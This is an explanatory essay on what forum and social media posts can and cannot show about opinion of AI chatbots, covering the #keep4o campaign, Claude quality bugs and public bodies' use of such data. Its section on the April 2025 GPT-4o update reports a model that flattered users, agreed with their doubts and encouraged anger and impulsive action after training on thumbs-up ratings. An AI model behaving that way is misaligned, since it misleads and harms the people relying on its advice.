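On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. The share of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose by about ten percentage points, and users on X campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

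*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and checked it against ten categories, but about 59% fitted none of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or a source of comfort, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. A sentiment study would give the same negative label to a post from someone who had built a business around the model's habits and one from someone who had named it and said goodnight to it, although a company would need to help them differently.

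Lai also looked at which posts demanded rights, such as a say in the company's decisions. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% demanded rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Expressions of grief were not reliably more common in any of these groups. Lai concludes that people protested partly because OpenAI had removed the choice, whatever they thought of GPT-5. That is plausible, but the 51.6% figure represents 16 posts, and the rights category includes talk of choice and consent, so it partly overlaps by definition with posts about losing a choice.

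The study can't show how many users felt this way. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for longer, with 61,846 original posts up to March 2026, and found that users wanted GPT-4o back but also objected to changes made while it was still available. For example, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could move a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject to another model, whichever one the user had selected.

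OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. These reasons closely match Lai's two main themes. OpenAI says the feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. In the same announcement, it scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for two weeks later, on 13 February 2026, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

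Forum posts could not have supplied the 0.1% figure for users choosing GPT-4o, but it needs to be interpreted as carefully as a sentiment score. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, from April 2025, reports 500 million weekly users, and 0.1% of them is 500,000 people, or about 1,300 for every account in Lai's study. The percentage also depends on who could choose the model. If only paying users could select GPT-4o, and they made up 5% of all users, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. A count of users also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each of them.

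Users also complained that the new models were "cold" and "robotic", a claim researchers could test. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models and found that empathy was not what had changed. A clinical test may not detect what someone misses after a year of daily conversation. Still, the complaints are better evidence that people felt a loss than of what had changed in the model.

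### Two periods when Claude really was worse

The bugs that affected Claude in August 2025 are a harder test of forum data because they affected so few people at first. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

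Anthropic found the early complaints difficult to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose that 40% of a forum's posts are normally negative, and that a bug affects 1% of users. These users post three times as often as the rest, and only to complain. The negative share becomes

(0.99 × 40% + 0.01 × 3 × 100%) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 3) = 41.8%

The Delft study has about 340 posts a week about Anthropic's models from this period, which gives a weekly share a margin of error of about ±5 points, too wide to detect a rise of 1.8 points. Reading the posts would have worked better than scoring them, since another of the bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. If five people report the same strange symptom in one week, it is worth investigating even if the totals haven't moved.

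Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a routine change that day in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), ends on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

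The complaints of spring 2026 had three separate causes, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* sets out in detail.

| Change to Claude Code | In force | Effect on users | What Anthropic's tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
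| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, probably usage limits that ran out sooner | Nothing at first |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Nothing in weeks of testing, then a 3% drop in a broader test |

The lower effort setting was a misjudgment rather than a fault. The tests had measured the trade-off correctly, but Anthropic was wrong about which side users would prefer. Only users could show the company its mistake, and it reversed the change after they did.

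The second change was an ordinary bug that code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed. It occurred only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic credits the users who sent reports through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. A sentiment score records that the author was annoyed but omits these details.

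The delay hurt the company. Fortune reports that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

Companies have a reason to publish an account when they find a fault, but little reason to publish one about a month in which users complained and nothing had changed. These two episodes therefore don't show that forum users are usually right when they say a chatbot has got worse. A company could privately measure how often they are right by listing every week in which complaints rose by more than a set amount and counting the weeks in which engineers later found a cause. If engineers found a cause for four of 40 such alarms, the alarm's precision would be 0.10. The alarm might still be worthwhile if checking each one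 takes an afternoon.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, public complaints about an update to GPT-4o conflicted with OpenAI's own user ratings. OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update. Before the release, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with other users'. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that these users seemed to like the new version and that the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

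The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, complaints were spreading online and OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

A thumbs up rates a single answer. A user may well be pleased to hear once that her business plan is brilliant, but after hearing it about every plan for three days, she learns that the praise is worthless. OpenAI explained that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal based on them weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

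The public complaints were the better guide in this case, but a sentiment chart might have missed them. The Delft team's comparison for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in mid-April, covers the following 46 days and so includes the whole episode, yet the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models rose by 1.5 points. Sentiment scores, like thumbs-up ratings, measure whether people are pleased, so posts by people who enjoyed the flattery would have counted as praise.

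OpenAI now tests for flattery before a release and says it will block a release on its testers' judgement even when the metrics are good. The episode also makes it harder to interpret the campaign to keep GPT-4o a few months later. OpenAI had presented less emotional reliance on the chatbot as an improvement in GPT-5, while many campaigners mourned the closeness they had lost. Their posts show how strongly they were attached to the model, but finding out whether the attachment was good for them would require studying the people themselves.

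### Public bodies as readers

Wass and colleagues found in their health study that 65% of posts on X were positive. They recommend that health authorities use automated monitoring of social media, or "social listening", when assessing new technology, communicating risks and regulating. They took their approach from research that tracks confidence in vaccines.

The study's best argument is about privacy. About a third of the posts that took a position on privacy saw health AI as a threat to it, making it the most contested of the six subjects. The study cites earlier research in which newspapers in the United Arab Emirates and India didn't mention privacy in their coverage of AI. In surveys of patients, however, more than half were concerned about it. So the posts revealed a worry that part of the press had left out, though they probably understated it. A health ministry without its own survey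 could reasonably conclude that it should ask patients about privacy.

The same study also shows how a policy recommendation can go beyond its data. Wass and colleagues warn that frightening content spreads easily, noting that fearful posts reached close to 8,000 accounts on average. But posts that expressed anticipation or trust reached about 8,600. These figures don't show that fear spreads more widely than those emotions, so they don't justify a ministry campaign aimed specifically at the spread of fear.

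At least one public body has already used forum data. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an outage on 10 June 2025 at Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Posts per hour on the service's forum rose to more than 30 times the average, and negative posts surged. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The institute also surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census, of whom 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily.

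The survey and the forum complement each other, because the survey measures how common the habit is and the forum has reactions from a few hours of an outage that no pollster could have planned for. The institute refers to the activity of more than two million Reddit users, but that is roughly the forum's membership. Posts rose from about 33 in a normal hour to around 1,000 at the peak, so at most 0.04% of members were posting then. People also complain when a game or a bank's app stops working, and some accounts of withdrawal may be jokes. Comparing the outage with one at a popular game would help show how much of the reaction is particular to AI companions.

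This use of forum data was also modest. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as an accessible summary of what advanced AI can do, and informing the public about a problem requires less certainty than regulating it.

In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 11 policy researchers a tool that uses a language model to sort Reddit discussions into themes. The researchers saw it as a quick, rough input to their work, and some distrusted social media data because social media users don't represent the population. The team then applied the method to the economic effects of AI, drawing 122,191 quotations from about 5.5 million Reddit posts, and compared the themes with those from 1,058 chatbot-led interviews with a varied group of American adults. The method recovered many of the themes in established policy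 reports and found some newer concerns that were specific to particular communities. This makes it useful early in a project, when a researcher is deciding what to ask, but it can't replace the survey that follows.

### Reasons for a government to be careful

A government that uses forum posts to gauge opinion has to consider people who don't post. Civil Service World's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* reports that, in a UK government survey, anxiety about data and AI was stronger among people who make little use of digital technology than among the wider online population. Their absence from forums would make the public look less anxious than it is. Drexel University reports that trust outweighed distrust in posts by business leaders, academics and software developers, while distrust was more common in posts that the program attributed to the general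 public. A forum used mostly by developers would therefore show more trust than one used mostly by the general public.

Manipulation becomes more tempting once people know that an official is counting. A pollster chooses whom to ask, but anyone can post. On a forum with 300 posts a week, 40% of them negative, someone who adds 50 complaints raises the negative share to

(120 + 50) / 350 = 48.6%

One person with a chatbot can write a batch of fake forum posts in an evening. Even a sample of genuine posts can come from a small group, as in Lai's study, where 381 accounts wrote nearly 1,500 posts in nine days. Officials are unlikely to tell real posts from fake ones better than OpenAI's chief executive, who mistook praise for Codex for the work of bots even though he believed it was genuine. A ministry could still use forums to find problems if it checks them itself, because a planted complaint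 would then waste some time but not change its decision.

Privacy is a third difficulty, and researchers handle it differently. Wass and colleagues didn't seek ethical review because the posts were public and they reported only totals. The Drexel team had approval from its university's review board and showed its labellers posts without usernames. Lai's study also passed a review, but it prints posts word for word, including some about depression. The Delft team paraphrased its examples so that nobody could trace who wrote them. Quoting people who post under a campaign hashtag may be justified, since they want an audience. Someone who describes panic attacks to other members of a companion forum probably isn't writing for a government department, even though the forum is public.

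A public body should collect only what its question requires, drop usernames after counting authors, publish totals and paraphrases, and avoid profiling individuals. It also has to let outsiders check its work. Wass and colleagues can't share the posts they studied because of the licence they obtained them under. If a government relied on such data, the public would have to trust a figure that few people could verify. The government could at least publish its search terms, its labelling instructions and the results of its checks.

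If forum users seldom raise a subject such as ethics, that is poor evidence that the public doesn't care about it. In the Drexel study, judgments of integrity were rare compared with judgments of competence. The researchers suggest that people on social media write about immediate experience and leave wider concerns unstated. Measurement adds to the problem, because both human labellers and language models struggled to recognise judgments of integrity. Forum posts also underrepresent distant risks, since nobody can describe experiencing a danger that hasn't arrived. Surveys that ask about society directly find far more concern.

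Pessianzadeh and colleagues also warn against treating their results as "definitive judgments about the reliability or trustworthiness of GenAI systems themselves". People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. The flattering version of GPT-4o might well have increased trust among some of its users while giving them worse advice. A regulator that wants to know whether a chatbot is reliable has to test it. Trust figures are useful for decisions such as whether to warn people who rely on it too much or reassure people who avoid it without good reason.

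### A checklist for a published figure

The questions below apply to any percentage presented as a measure of opinion of AI on a forum or social network. If the publisher doesn't answer the first four, the figure isn't worth quoting. The answers to the other four determine how strong a conclusion it can support. The table gives the answers for two figures from published studies.

| Question | Delft study: 38% of posts negative | Health study: 65% of posts positive |
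|---|---|---|
| What did the team count? | Posts, including several by the same author | Posts, including those by companies and automated accounts |
| What did the label measure? | Attitude to one named chatbot | Attitude to AI in health |
| Which posts did the team leave out? | Removed posts, bare links, posts naming no chatbot or several | Duplicates (half the collection) and posts not in English |
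| How did people check the labels? | Three people read 150 posts, and a third of the program's positive labels were wrong | Researchers labelled 150 posts, and the program's F1 was 0.71 |
| Did the team correct the total for wrong labels? | No, and a correction gives about 31% | No |
| Who had a reason to post? | Enthusiasts and people with a problem | Companies, conference organisers, researchers, patients |
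| Is there a comparison? | Other companies and periods, with the same method | A 2023 survey in which 58% of patients were positive |
| How old are the posts? | October 2022 to December 2025, before the 2026 models | 2023 |

After these checks, the Delft figure supports a claim such as "On 20 Reddit forums about chatbots, posts about a single product were negative about twice as often as they were positive." The health figure supports "English posts on X about AI in health in 2023 were mostly favourable, and many were promotional." Neither figure supports a headline claiming that 38% of users are unhappy with their chatbot or that 65% of people welcome AI in hospitals, because both figures are shares of posts, not of people.
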